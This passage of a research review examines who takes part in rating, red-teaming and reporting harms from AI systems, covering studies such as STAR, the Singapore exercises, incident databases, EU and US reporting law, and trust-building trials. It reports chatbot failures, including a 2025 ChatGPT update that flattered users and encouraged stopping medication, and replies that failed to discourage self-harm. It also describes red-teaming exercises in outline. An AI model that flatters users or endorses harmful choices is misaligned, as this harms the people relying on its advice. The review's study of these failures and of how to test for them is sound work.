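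Annotators may reproduce the designers' views even when a company wants the annotators' own. Munir and colleagues describe workers in insecure jobs who give the answers they think the requester expects, because they fear losing pay if they disagree. An annotator who mistrusts a company but needs the income might do the same. The ratings would then omit that person's opinion, and counting participants would not reveal the omission.

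### Ratings that are not preferences

A more basic objection is that many ratings do not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. It divides ratings into four kinds: answers given without a preference, preferences made up on the spot, errors caused by the question and genuine preferences. To tell these apart, it proposes checking whether a person gives the same answer at a later date, with different wording or with the options reordered. People may also understand a word like "helpful" differently, so even a perfectly consistent rater can be answering a different question from the one the developer intended.

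Ghafouri and colleagues tested the idea on PRISM and a dataset of harm ratings. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also have changed some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6%. But the inconsistent annotators' ratings leaned in a particular direction, which carelessness alone would not produce.

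When people have no real preference on a question, their answers are random and so unrelated to their willingness to take part. The absence of mistrustful people would make no difference on such questions, so the concern about missing raters applies mainly to questions on which people hold firm views. Removing inconsistent annotators could also change the make-up of the sample, as refusals do, if such annotators are more common in some groups.

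PRISM-X suggests that people have fairly stable principles but much less stable opinions about particular answers. When participants saw the statement they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their views. But when people scored and ranked the same four conversations minutes apart, 31% of the time the conversation they scored highest was not the one they ranked first. Developers mostly collect opinions about particular answers.

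### The missing measurement

The datasets record raters' age, gender, ethnicity and politics, but these are poor proxies for their trust in whoever collects the ratings. HUMAINE asked people to compare models on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", but that question concerns the models' answers, not the companies, and 65% of comparisons on it ended in a tie. The literature lacks a study that measures trust among both the people who rate and the people who refuse, and tests whether the refusers would have rated differently.

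Such a study could add randomly assigned payments, like those in the Chicago experiment, to a panel survey. A polling organisation would first ask 10,000 panel members how they expect a particular AI company to treat them. It would then invite all of them to rate answers for that company, offering a random half $5 and the other half $100.

The two offers would allow the researchers to estimate the opinions of people who refused the low one. Suppose the results for one pair of answers were as follows:

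| Offer | Invited | Took part | Preferred X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |
| $100 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,200 (48%) |

Because the offers were assigned at random, about 1,000 of the people who accepted $100 would also have accepted $5, and about 600 of those would prefer X. The other 1,500 took part only because of the higher payment. They cast the remaining 600 votes for X, so 40% of them prefer it, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This assumes that the payment does not change anyone's opinion of the answers and that everyone who would accept $5 would also accept $100.

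If these extra participants had also reported less trust in the earlier survey, the researchers could compare them with more trusting people of the same age, race and education. Any remaining difference in their ratings would come from selection within demographic groups, which demographic weighting cannot correct. Training one reward model on the $5 ratings and another on the $100 ratings would show whether the difference was large enough to change which answers a chatbot learns to give.

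The researchers could also vary who receives the ratings, to separate mistrust of the company from a general dislike of such tasks. Half the invitations would offer the same task and pay on behalf of a university, which would actually receive the data. If mistrust of the company keeps people away, those who reported mistrusting it should accept the university's invitation more often than the company's, while others should accept both about equally often. The study would still miss anyone who refuses to join a panel or turns down $100.

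## Red-teaming studies: who tests the models and what they find

Developers need varied raters to estimate what people prefer, but they need varied red-team testers to find faults that only some people would notice. One tester who finds a fault can be enough to get it fixed. Suppose a chatbot demeans members of group B in a way that only they would notice, and each tester from B has a 2% chance of coming across it. With 100 testers from B, the chance that at least one finds the fault is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. With 50 testers it is 64%. With none it is zero, and reweighting the other testers' results can't reveal the fault.

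Mistrust would hide faults if it kept away from testing groups that would find faults others miss. Some evidence suggests that people recognise harms to their own group that others overlook. But no known study has measured whether people who mistrust AI companies are less likely to test their models.

### How organisations find testers

Developers have their models tested by their own staff, outside experts under contract (such as those OpenAI selects) and crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. Organisers of public events admit almost anyone, while some researchers look for members of a group that a model might harm.

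*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic exercise with crowdworkers. In August 2023, people at the hacking conference DEF CON tested models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, recruited a deliberately diverse team for Google DeepMind. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the US standards agency NIST opened to every adult in the country. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has run two exercises across Asia (*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, 2025; *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

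| Exercise | Testers | How they came to take part | Published background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 | Paid crowdwork | 82% White, 9% Black, 1% Hispanic (115 people answered) |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | Attended the conference | Included people from 16 community colleges |
| STAR, 2024 | 225 | Paid, recruited for diversity | 55% White, 24% Black, 13% Hispanic (testers and annotators) |
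| NIST, 2024 | 457 | Open enrolment | Varied, without figures |
| Singapore, 2024 | 54 experts, 308 online | Experts came through national institutes | Nine countries |
| Singapore, 2026 | Over 80 | Not explained | 14 countries |

For the 2026 exercise, IMDA lists a partner institute in each of the 14 countries but does not explain how the testers were chosen.

Only 115 of Anthropic's 324 testers answered a survey about themselves, so the backgrounds of most are unknown. One of the 115 was Hispanic, although Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of the US population. Anthropic collected the attacks anonymously, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether different groups found different faults. About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, and some testers were much more effective than others.

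The organisers of the generative AI red-teaming challenge at DEF CON 31 tried to reach people beyond the conference's usual visitors. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, reports that college students and people from community organisations took part. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), gives no breakdown of participants by race, gender or age.

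Some exercises select or reward testers based on their results. After the NIST exercise, organisers chose the team for a second event from the 30 highest scorers. In a 2025 contest run with the UK AI Security Institute, the company Gray Swan (2025) awarded $171,800 in prizes. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

Less is known about company staff. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with red teamers. Only two were women, and the average age was 26. The researchers recruited them through social networks and personal referrals, so these figures may not represent the profession.

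### Matching testers to the groups concerned

STAR is the most direct test of whether a tester's identity matters. Each tester received randomly generated instructions that named a rule for the chatbot to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a target group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the target group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders carried out the other half. Annotators, usually from the target group, then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule. Weidinger and colleagues also collected judgements from outsiders for comparison.

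| Result | Members of the group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Conversations judged to break the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Conversations judged to break the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% |
| Conversations judged to break either rule | 45% | 39% |

Neither difference in attack success was statistically significant. The differences in judgements were significant for hate speech and for both rules together, but not for stereotypes alone. Weidinger and colleagues give the last figure for outsiders as 30% in their text, but as 38% or 39% in their tables.

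Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to flattering stereotypes. A disclaimer or a refusal more often reassured outsiders, but they also objected more when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Most conversations had judges from only one group, so differences between the conversations could explain part of the gap.

STAR could not show whether people with different backgrounds would choose to look for different faults, because its instructions told testers what to look for. A comparison with other exercises suggests that this choice matters. Anthropic's crowdworkers often asked for help with malicious acts, while DEF CON's participants often went after passwords and personal data. Weidinger and colleagues also examined conversations that ordinary users had flagged as unsatisfactory. About 30% of these concerned advice and recommendations,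 compared with less than 2% of the conversations in each red-teaming exercise. The exercises used different instructions and models as well as different testers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who took part.

### Singapore's multicultural exercise

In Singapore's 2024 exercise, 54 local experts from fields such as linguistics and sociology decided which faults to look for, after first discussing which biases caused most concern in their countries. Indian participants named caste, which was not among the nine categories of the American benchmark that IMDA used to start the discussion. Vietnamese participants named prejudice against the young, whereas Western discussions of age bias usually concern the old.

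The experts then tested four models in English and their regional languages, writing as ordinary users would. Annotators accepted 1,335 of their 2,209 submissions as real examples of bias. Regional languages accounted for 69% of the accepted examples, but that share depends on how many attempts people made in each language, so it is not a failure rate. IMDA also notes that the testers' language skills affected the result.

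The 2026 exercise tested whether applications would reveal protected information. In one case, which may not be typical, a participant needed more than an hour to obtain it in English but got it immediately in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Both exercises show that local testers can find local faults, but neither included a comparison team of outsiders, so we can't tell how many of those faults outsiders would have missed.

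### Testing by people who face the stereotype

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied how red-teaming affects the testers. The researchers recruited students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers selected 20, and they excluded seven who showed signs of trauma, so the number of participants doesn't show how many people were willing to take part.

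Each participant received about 20 minutes of training, then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express the stereotype. They filled in psychological questionnaires before and after, took a break with a guided meditation, and gave an interview. The session lasted two to two and a half hours and paid $38.

Participants based their tests on situations in which they or people they knew had faced prejudice, such as job interviews, dating and looking for work as a tutor. When a reply made them uneasy in a familiar way, they asked follow-up questions. They judged some replies harmful even though they contained no insult, such as when a chatbot treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it by themselves. By their own judgement, 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were unclear.

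The questionnaires showed these changes:

| Measure | Change | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, a value of 1.08 would mean about 86% of people became more distressed. With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest fall in personal self-esteem. Five people had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One participant felt the chatbot was voicing what society secretly thought.

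In the interviews, rather than the questionnaires, participants described benefits including pride in their success, a better understanding of AI's faults and a sense of protecting others like them. Some were also comforted when a chatbot refused to repeat the stereotype. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again.

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the distress came from being a target of the stereotype, or whether other testers would have found fewer faults. They also did not follow up with participants. Anthropic's crowdworkers generally enjoyed their work and reported little distress, but they could choose topics they felt comfortable with.

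### Why people may be less willing to test than to rate

Researchers have documented several drawbacks of red teaming, but the idea that these drawbacks make people less willing to test models than to rate answers is still conjecture.

The Korean study documented distress among its participants, but most wanted to continue. People who expected to find the work unbearable probably never answered the advertisement. If members of stigmatised groups have to read abuse about themselves while other testers do not, the work is harder for them. This could produce a participation gap even if both groups trusted the company equally.

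Pay varies widely. STAR paid testers at least a local living wage for their time, while Gray Swan's prizes came to about ten cents per attempt and went only to winners. Earlier research reviewed by Ren and colleagues found that related work on AI ethics inside companies often falls to women and minorities, who volunteer for it and gain little in their careers. It is unknown whether outsiders avoid red teaming because they expect similar treatment.

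Outsiders who test a model without permission may also break the company's terms of service and risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Kennedy and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and others for a "safe harbor" to protect such testing. In cybersecurity, testers usually agree formal rules with an organisation beforehand and follow established procedures for disclosing their findings. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that AI red teaming lacks equivalents. People who expect a company to act in bad faith have more reason to fear these risks, but no one has measured how many are deterred. Public events reduce the risks because companies agree to the tests.

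Testers may also doubt that anyone will act on their findings. Ren and colleagues found that resistance and inertia inside organisations made red teaming less effective. Vulnerable testers were marginalised, and subtle risks to vulnerable users often stayed hidden until after release. These findings concern people already doing the work and do not show that others stay away because they have heard of such problems.

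### Skill, identity and automated testing

One could object that finding faults takes skill, whatever the tester's background. STAR found no clear difference in attack success between members of a group and outsiders, and Anthropic's testers varied greatly in ability. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cybersecurity, because real attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. Automation strengthens the objection, because software can make far more attempts than people can. IMDA is looking for ways to automate its tests because human testing and annotation take many resources.

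The objection is persuasive for faults that are easy to recognise, such as a leaked password, but weaker when people disagree about what counts as harm. In STAR, identity made a clearer difference to judging the chatbot's replies than to provoking them. If software produced 10,000 conversations like those in STAR, members of the targeted groups would flag 4,500 and outsiders 3,900 at the study's rates. Producing ten times as many conversations would not close the gap, because outsiders would still flag a smaller share. Treating that gap as missed harm assumes that members' judgements are the right standard, which is partly a question of whose opinion should count.

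An AI judge would have the same difficulty. In the 2025 comparison of AI raters with people, telling the AI which group to represent barely improved its safety judgements. Newer models may do better, but developers would still need members of the group to check them.

Some red-teaming skill is also easy to acquire. The Korean participants had only brief training, and the Singapore experts were specialists in language and culture, not AI. The experts used a single prompt for 86% of their accepted examples, although the scoring rewarded short attempts. Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists when a test covers social harms.

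Whose absence matters most therefore depends on the fault that testers are looking for. A developer worried about hacking could lose more if a few exceptional hackers mistrust it than if some demographic groups take part less than others. To find demeaning stereotypes, a developer needs people who would recognise the insult, and they may have the most to lose by taking part.

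## AI incident records: whose harms are counted

Some faults that testers miss are discovered after release, when a system harms someone and the victim or someone else reports it. The largest public records of such harm come from news stories. These records contain many more American incidents than Indian ones, and many more scams than unfair hiring decisions. Nobody can tell from these records alone how much of the imbalance comes from press coverage and how much from victims not reporting harm.

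### Who has to trust whom

Four kinds of record exist, and each needs a different person to come forward:

| Record | Who comes forward | Whom that person has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| News catalogues, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor | A victim or witness, unless a journalist finds the harm in a court file or public post | The journalist |
| Reports by affected individuals | The person harmed, or someone close to them | The company, hospital or public office that receives the report |
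| Mandatory reports by developers | Company staff | The regulator, which learns the company's secrets and mistakes |
| Disclosures by employees | A worker who knows of a danger | The recipient and the courts, to prevent retaliation |

Mandatory reports also require trust in the other direction, because the regulator relies on the company to look for incidents and admit them.

A person who mistrusts a company may still talk to a journalist, so mistrust could reduce complaints to the company while adding news stories to AI incident catalogues.

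### Skews in the news catalogues

Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which ones describe an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents and that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors had simply read an article about an incident and sent it in.

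The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses language models to find incidents in the news for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It is still developing a way for people to submit incidents themselves, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In mid-November 2026, the monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards. This total is not a count of people harmed, because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. One listed hazard is a United Nations meeting about autonomous weapons.

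A third catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, records the country of each incident. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted its entries in May 2024. Their figures can be set beside a separate sample of news articles about AI from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025):

| Country | Share of 905 incidents | Share of 42,853 news articles about AI |
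|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.9% | 42.9% |
| United Kingdom | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| India | 2.3% | 11.6% |

The American share of incidents is about the same as the American share of news articles about AI. India's share of incidents is a fifth of its share of articles, so a lack of AI news does not explain its low count. Indian newspapers may write more about AI businesses than about AI harms, contributors may not read them, or people harmed in India may be less willing to talk to reporters. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose which countries and outlets to sample.

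Which incidents get recorded probably depends heavily on what contributors read. Agarwal and Nene found that the most common sources in the AI Incident Database were the *Guardian* (143 reports), the *Verge* (95) and the *New York Times* (94). Seven submitter names, one of which covers all anonymous contributors, accounted for more than 70% of the database's incidents.

A region can use AI widely and still have few recorded incidents. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites research that documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, mostly in welfare, health, education, justice and public security. But the paper found very few published audits by outsiders anywhere in the Global South, so hardly anyone is checking whether these systems harm people.

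The catalogues also include some types of harm more than others. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, sorted them by theme in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) and counted 27 scams and 25 political influence operations, but only 8 cases about policing, surveillance and other institutional decisions, and 5 about jobs, pricing and profiling. He warns that these numbers do not measure how often each harm occurs. Journalists can find a scam video that uses a celebrity's face because it is public, but a rejected job application usually leaves nothing for them to see.

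Incident records can easily miss harms that build up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that someone could report. Every account in its collection came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child.

### Press coverage or silence

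Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass before it appears in a catalogue:

1. The harm is detectable.
2. Someone recognises that AI caused it.
3. Someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The catalogue picks up the report.
6. The report fits the catalogue's definition of an incident.

If half of all cases pass each of six filters, one in 64 ends up in the catalogue. If mistrust then halved the share of cases that people report, one in 128 would appear. The count would fall by the same amount if people kept reporting as before but the catalogue picked up half as many of their reports.

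Atherton's work on Kosovo shows how much the fifth filter can matter. After seeing reports of fake videos around an election there, he worked backwards through the local news. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Local journalists had already covered these cases, so the earlier gap came from a lack of searching. But all 15 involve fake images or videos, mostly about politics, which journalists could see for themselves without a private person coming forward. A similar search might find far fewer cases in which an algorithm wrongly denied someone a benefit.

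Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The OECD observes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the rising count partly reflects the growing amount of news about AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that counts could also be biased downward, because journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. It suggests that underreporting is probably the larger problem but does not measure it.

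Some people harmed by AI don't report it because they don't know it happened. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) points out that racial discrimination can be hidden inside an algorithm, so that people suffer it without knowing. Greater trust in the company or the regulator would not lead them to report it.

### What the law requires and protects

Companies seldom acknowledge AI incidents in their financial filings. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three catalogues into one list of 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with companies' mandatory filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

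These filings are meant for investors, and a single incident rarely affects the finances of a company the size of Alphabet. Companies may also have admitted some incidents elsewhere. The comparison leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Still, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also concludes that developers have weak incentives to share some of what they learn from incidents, which is an argument for compulsory reporting.

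The EU AI Act, whose obligations take effect in stages, requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms most people would call serious.

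California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act are narrower. They apply to only a handful of frontier developers and mainly concern catastrophes. *The Paypers* reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for developers before its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers there will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California.

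Individuals have a broader right to complain in the EU than in California, whose portal covers only near-catastrophic events. Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. The Act set this right to start on 2 August 2026. The authority has to take complaints into account in its supervision, but the article does not entitle the complainant to compensation. A bad experience is not enough for a complaint, because the complainant also has to know that an AI system was involved and suspect a breach of the law.

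Whistleblower protection also varies. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and that directive protects contractors and former staff as well as current employees. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who rates chatbot answers, or an engineer who finds that a hiring model rejects disabled applicants, would have to rely on more general laws. The RAISE Act, as New York's governor signed it in December 2025, has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

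SB 53 addresses the fear that nobody will read a report by requiring large developers to send monthly updates on the investigation to employees who use the anonymous internal channel. It does not guarantee updates to members of the public who use the state's portal.

### Aggregated individual reporting

A regulator or company could also collect ordinary bad experiences and look for patterns in them. Dai, Raji and colleagues first proposed this idea in 2025 and develop it in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026). Unlike a news catalogue, their reporting channel would cover one AI system. People affected by the system would report problems, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger action. Dai and colleagues know of no public channel like this in mainstream use for AI.

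In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained on social media that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The problem affected many kinds of users and made for funny or shocking posts, so complaints spread quickly. A fault that harmed only a small group might never have attracted the company's attention.

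The first design choice is who runs the reporting channel. The developer knows the system best and can fix it, but can also ignore reports or hide the results. A government office or charity can apply public or legal pressure but sees little beyond the reports. A business customer can also run the channel. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected clinicians' feedback on an AI tool for writing medical notes. A patient who mistrusts the tool's developer might be more willing to report a problem to the hospital.

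In American aviation, one agency receives confidential safety reports and another punishes violations. Pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported promptly. An AI regulator could similarly let an independent body receive reports from developers' staff. This model applies less directly to the public, since a person harmed by a chatbot usually fears being ignored more than being punished.

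The administrator also has to decide how people learn of the channel and what information they must report. A button beside each chatbot answer is easy for users to find, but it does not reach their worried relatives or people whom an automated system has rejected. Asking for race, age or medical history can help the administrator discover which groups the system harms, but the people who most fear misuse of their data may abandon the report when they reach those questions.

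Two older American systems show that how reports are handled also matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing those complaints together, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. The vaccine database is meant to detect side effects that occur unusually often, and it has uncovered several. An AI reporting channel could both get people a response and detect patterns across reports. A personal response would give people a reason to report even if they doubted that their case would change the system, though no one has tested this with AI.

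Dai and colleagues foresee several ways in which their proposal could fail:

- Affected people may not know that the channel exists, or may find reporting too burdensome.
- Organised campaigns or careless complaints may swamp useful reports.
- A developer may refuse to act on the results or keep them secret.
- A charity may run out of money, as many outside auditors have.

Only some of these failures involve mistrust. Advertising and a shorter form might help with the others, but neither would persuade someone who expects the company to suppress the complaint.

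Another proposal, *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations* (Mushkani, 2025), would score community reports about AI-generated images of cities in a way meant to keep the loudest groups from dominating. The score multiplies four numbers between 0 and 1: severity, volume, the quality of the evidence and how closely the reporters resemble the population. A score of at least 0.12 would trigger a repair. But this formula could penalise a minority for reporting harm that only its members suffer. If severity and evidence were both 0.8 and volume were near 1, a group rated 0.9 for representativeness would score about 0.58, while a group rated 0.1 would score about 0.06, too low to trigger a repair. Measuring representativeness against the people at risk, instead of the whole city, would reduce this problem. Mushkani tested the method only on 240 simulated reports.

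### What could play the part of the gunshot sensor

The microphones in the police study were useful because they detected gunfire whether or not anyone called. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be an audit of its logs in which auditors draw conversations at random, identify harmful failures and check which ones users had reported.

Suppose that auditors find 1,000 conversations with dangerous medical advice. From an earlier survey, they know that 600 of the users trusted the company and 400 did not:

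| Users | Dangerous answers found | Reported by the user | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the company | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Mistrust the company | 400 | 8 | 2% |

The 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It also could not arise merely because one group received more bad advice, since the auditors count only people who received it. To attribute the gap to mistrust, the auditors would still have to compare users with similar knowledge of the reporting button and similar ability to recognise the advice as dangerous.

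The auditors' own judgement could bias the result. In the red-teaming study STAR, outsiders flagged fewer hateful replies than members of the targeted group did. If auditors overlook insults that members of a group notice but do not report, the group's reporting rate will look too high. Users may also not want strangers to read their conversations. Software such as Anthropic's Clio, which sorts conversations into clusters and labels them, could do some of the reading. But the company controls the logs, so people who mistrust it may also doubt an audit unless outsiders choose the sample.

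Mengesha and colleagues' work on suicide and self-harm shows what an independent estimate can add. OpenAI had published the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%) and the results of tests of its models' replies. Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
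|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |

According to the estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by about 70%, but their share of all such conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Someone who looked only at the catalogue might instead conclude that chatbots had become three times as dangerous.

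The estimates are uncertain because they rely on OpenAI's own figures and assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The millions of failures may be an overestimate, since OpenAI's tests used especially challenging conversations. Dividing six by 4 million would not give a reporting rate, because the catalogue mostly records deaths and injuries, while the estimate counts any conversation with a bad reply.

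Other systems would need different benchmarks. For self-driving cars, Mengesha and colleagues regard official crash filings as a direct measure of harm. An auditor could test a hiring model by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, then compare the rate of unfair rejections with the number of complaints.

### Duplicate reports and private harms

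The method that uses duplicate reports of fallen trees requires an office to recognise when two people are describing the same problem. An office could do this with reports about a chatbot if each one includes the date, the model version, the question and the answer. If two people report that the same version recommended the same dangerous dose of a drug, they are probably describing one fault. The period for counting duplicates could start at the first report and end when the developer fixes the fault.

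The news catalogues cannot show how many victims reported the same incident. The number of articles about it reflects how much attention journalists paid, and newspapers often follow each other's stories. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage may appear as a new incident. Some official data also make incidents hard to count. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms publish how many notices they receive about illegal content, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that these totals do not separate out multiple notices about the same incident.

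The method does not work for a private, one-time harm, such as a wrongful loan refusal, because no second person sees it. The office could instead treat all wrongful refusals by one model as a single fault, but it would then have to assume that applicants could recognise the error and reported it independently.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too private or diffuse for incident reports. A survey modelled on the one for crime victims could ask a random sample of people whether an AI system had harmed them, whether they reported it and, if not, why not. The answers would distinguish people who didn't know of a way to report harm from those who expected the company to ignore them. The survey would still miss people who do not know they were harmed, and mistrustful people might refuse to answer it.

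None of the studies of AI incidents described here measured how often people report AI harms by demographic group or by how much they trust whoever receives the report. In the hospital study, Dai and colleagues observed that clinicians differed in how they gave feedback, but their analysis did not yet account for this. Their 2026 proposal still lists who is more likely to report, and why, as a question for future research.

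## Trials of trust-building: what changed behaviour and what did not

It is easier to improve what people say about an institution than to get more of them to take part. In the trials and natural experiments below, behaviour changed most clearly when Black men in Oakland talked with Black doctors, and when the US government reduced the risk that a call to the police would lead to deportation. Police visits and information about who had joined earlier research improved people's opinions, but researchers measured only what people said they would do. Payment differs from all of these because it can raise participation without changing what people expect of the institution.

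### Who makes the request

Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, tested whether Black men accept more preventive care from Black doctors. They recruited over 1,300 Black men at about 20 barbershops and two flea markets in Oakland, California, and gave each a coupon for a free health check. About half came to the clinic. There, a tablet showed each man a photo of his randomly assigned Black or non-Black doctor, and he chose which of five services he wanted: four health checks and a flu vaccination. He could change his choices after meeting the doctor.

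When they had seen only a photo of the doctor, men with Black doctors chose as many services as the other men. After meeting the doctor, they were 18 percentage points more likely than the others to accept a service. The gap was widest for tests that required blood, at 20 points for diabetes and 26 for cholesterol.

This was a change in behaviour, but trust may not have caused it. Alsan and colleagues think the main reason was better communication, because the men were more likely to discuss their health with a Black doctor. The men rated both groups of doctors equally highly on feedback forms. The study had only 14 doctors, so a few persuasive ones could also have affected the result, although it held when the researchers left out the most successful Black doctor and the least successful of the others.

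City Journal's *Disastrous Push to Resegregate Health Care* criticizes the study's methods and warns that matching patients with doctors of their own race would bring back segregation. The warning applies only to that policy, and a health system could instead train more Black doctors and let patients choose their own.

The trial provides little evidence about who comes forward. The men learned who their doctor was only at the clinic, so his race could not have influenced whether they came. Those who came were more often unemployed than those who stayed away (31% against 18%) and in worse health, so need, as well as trust, probably affected attendance.

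In an online experiment reported in *Investigator racial diversity and clinical trial participation*, Alsan, Campbell and colleagues (2025) showed 323 Black American adults a photo of a real government scientist and asked how interested they would be in joining a study led by that person. Interest was 0.35 standard deviations, or about 13%, higher if the scientist was Black. Whether the scientist was the same sex as the respondent made no difference. The effect of race shrank by about a third when the researchers accounted for how trustworthy each scientist seemed to people, and by a similar amount when they accounted for attractiveness.

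These people only marked a ten-point scale and did not have to join anything. The Oakland men made real choices, and a photo did not change those choices, which gives reason to doubt that the extra interest would lead to enrolment. But the Oakland men had already come to the clinic, and a photo might matter more to someone still deciding whether to come. If the conversation made the difference in Oakland, an AI company would gain more by employing people from a community to explain a task and answer questions than by putting their photos on its invitations.

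### Showing that people like oneself were included

Past exclusion can discourage people from taking part. *Representation and Extrapolation* (Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues, 2022) models how this could happen in medical research. In the model, a patient joins a trial if the expected benefit plus a random personal factor at least equals the trouble of taking part. Patients expect more benefit from a new drug if people like them took part in earlier successful trials. If those trials included few Black patients, fewer Black patients will agree to join the next one, so it will also include few of them.

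To test part of this model, the researchers told 275 people with high blood pressure about a real drug that had worked about equally well at two trial sites. They randomly varied which site people read about. At one, fewer than 1% of participants were Black, and at the other 15% were. A separate group of 272 people saw similar information and said whether they would join a future trial. The larger Black share had these effects on Black respondents:

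| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Considered the results relevant to them | Up 0.78 standard deviations |
| Expected the drug to work as well for them as in the trial | Up 20 percentage points |
| Wanted to ask their doctor about the drug | No clear change |
| Willing to join a similar trial | Up 0.39 standard deviations |

Black respondents also considered the researchers more trustworthy. White respondents' answers did not clearly change.

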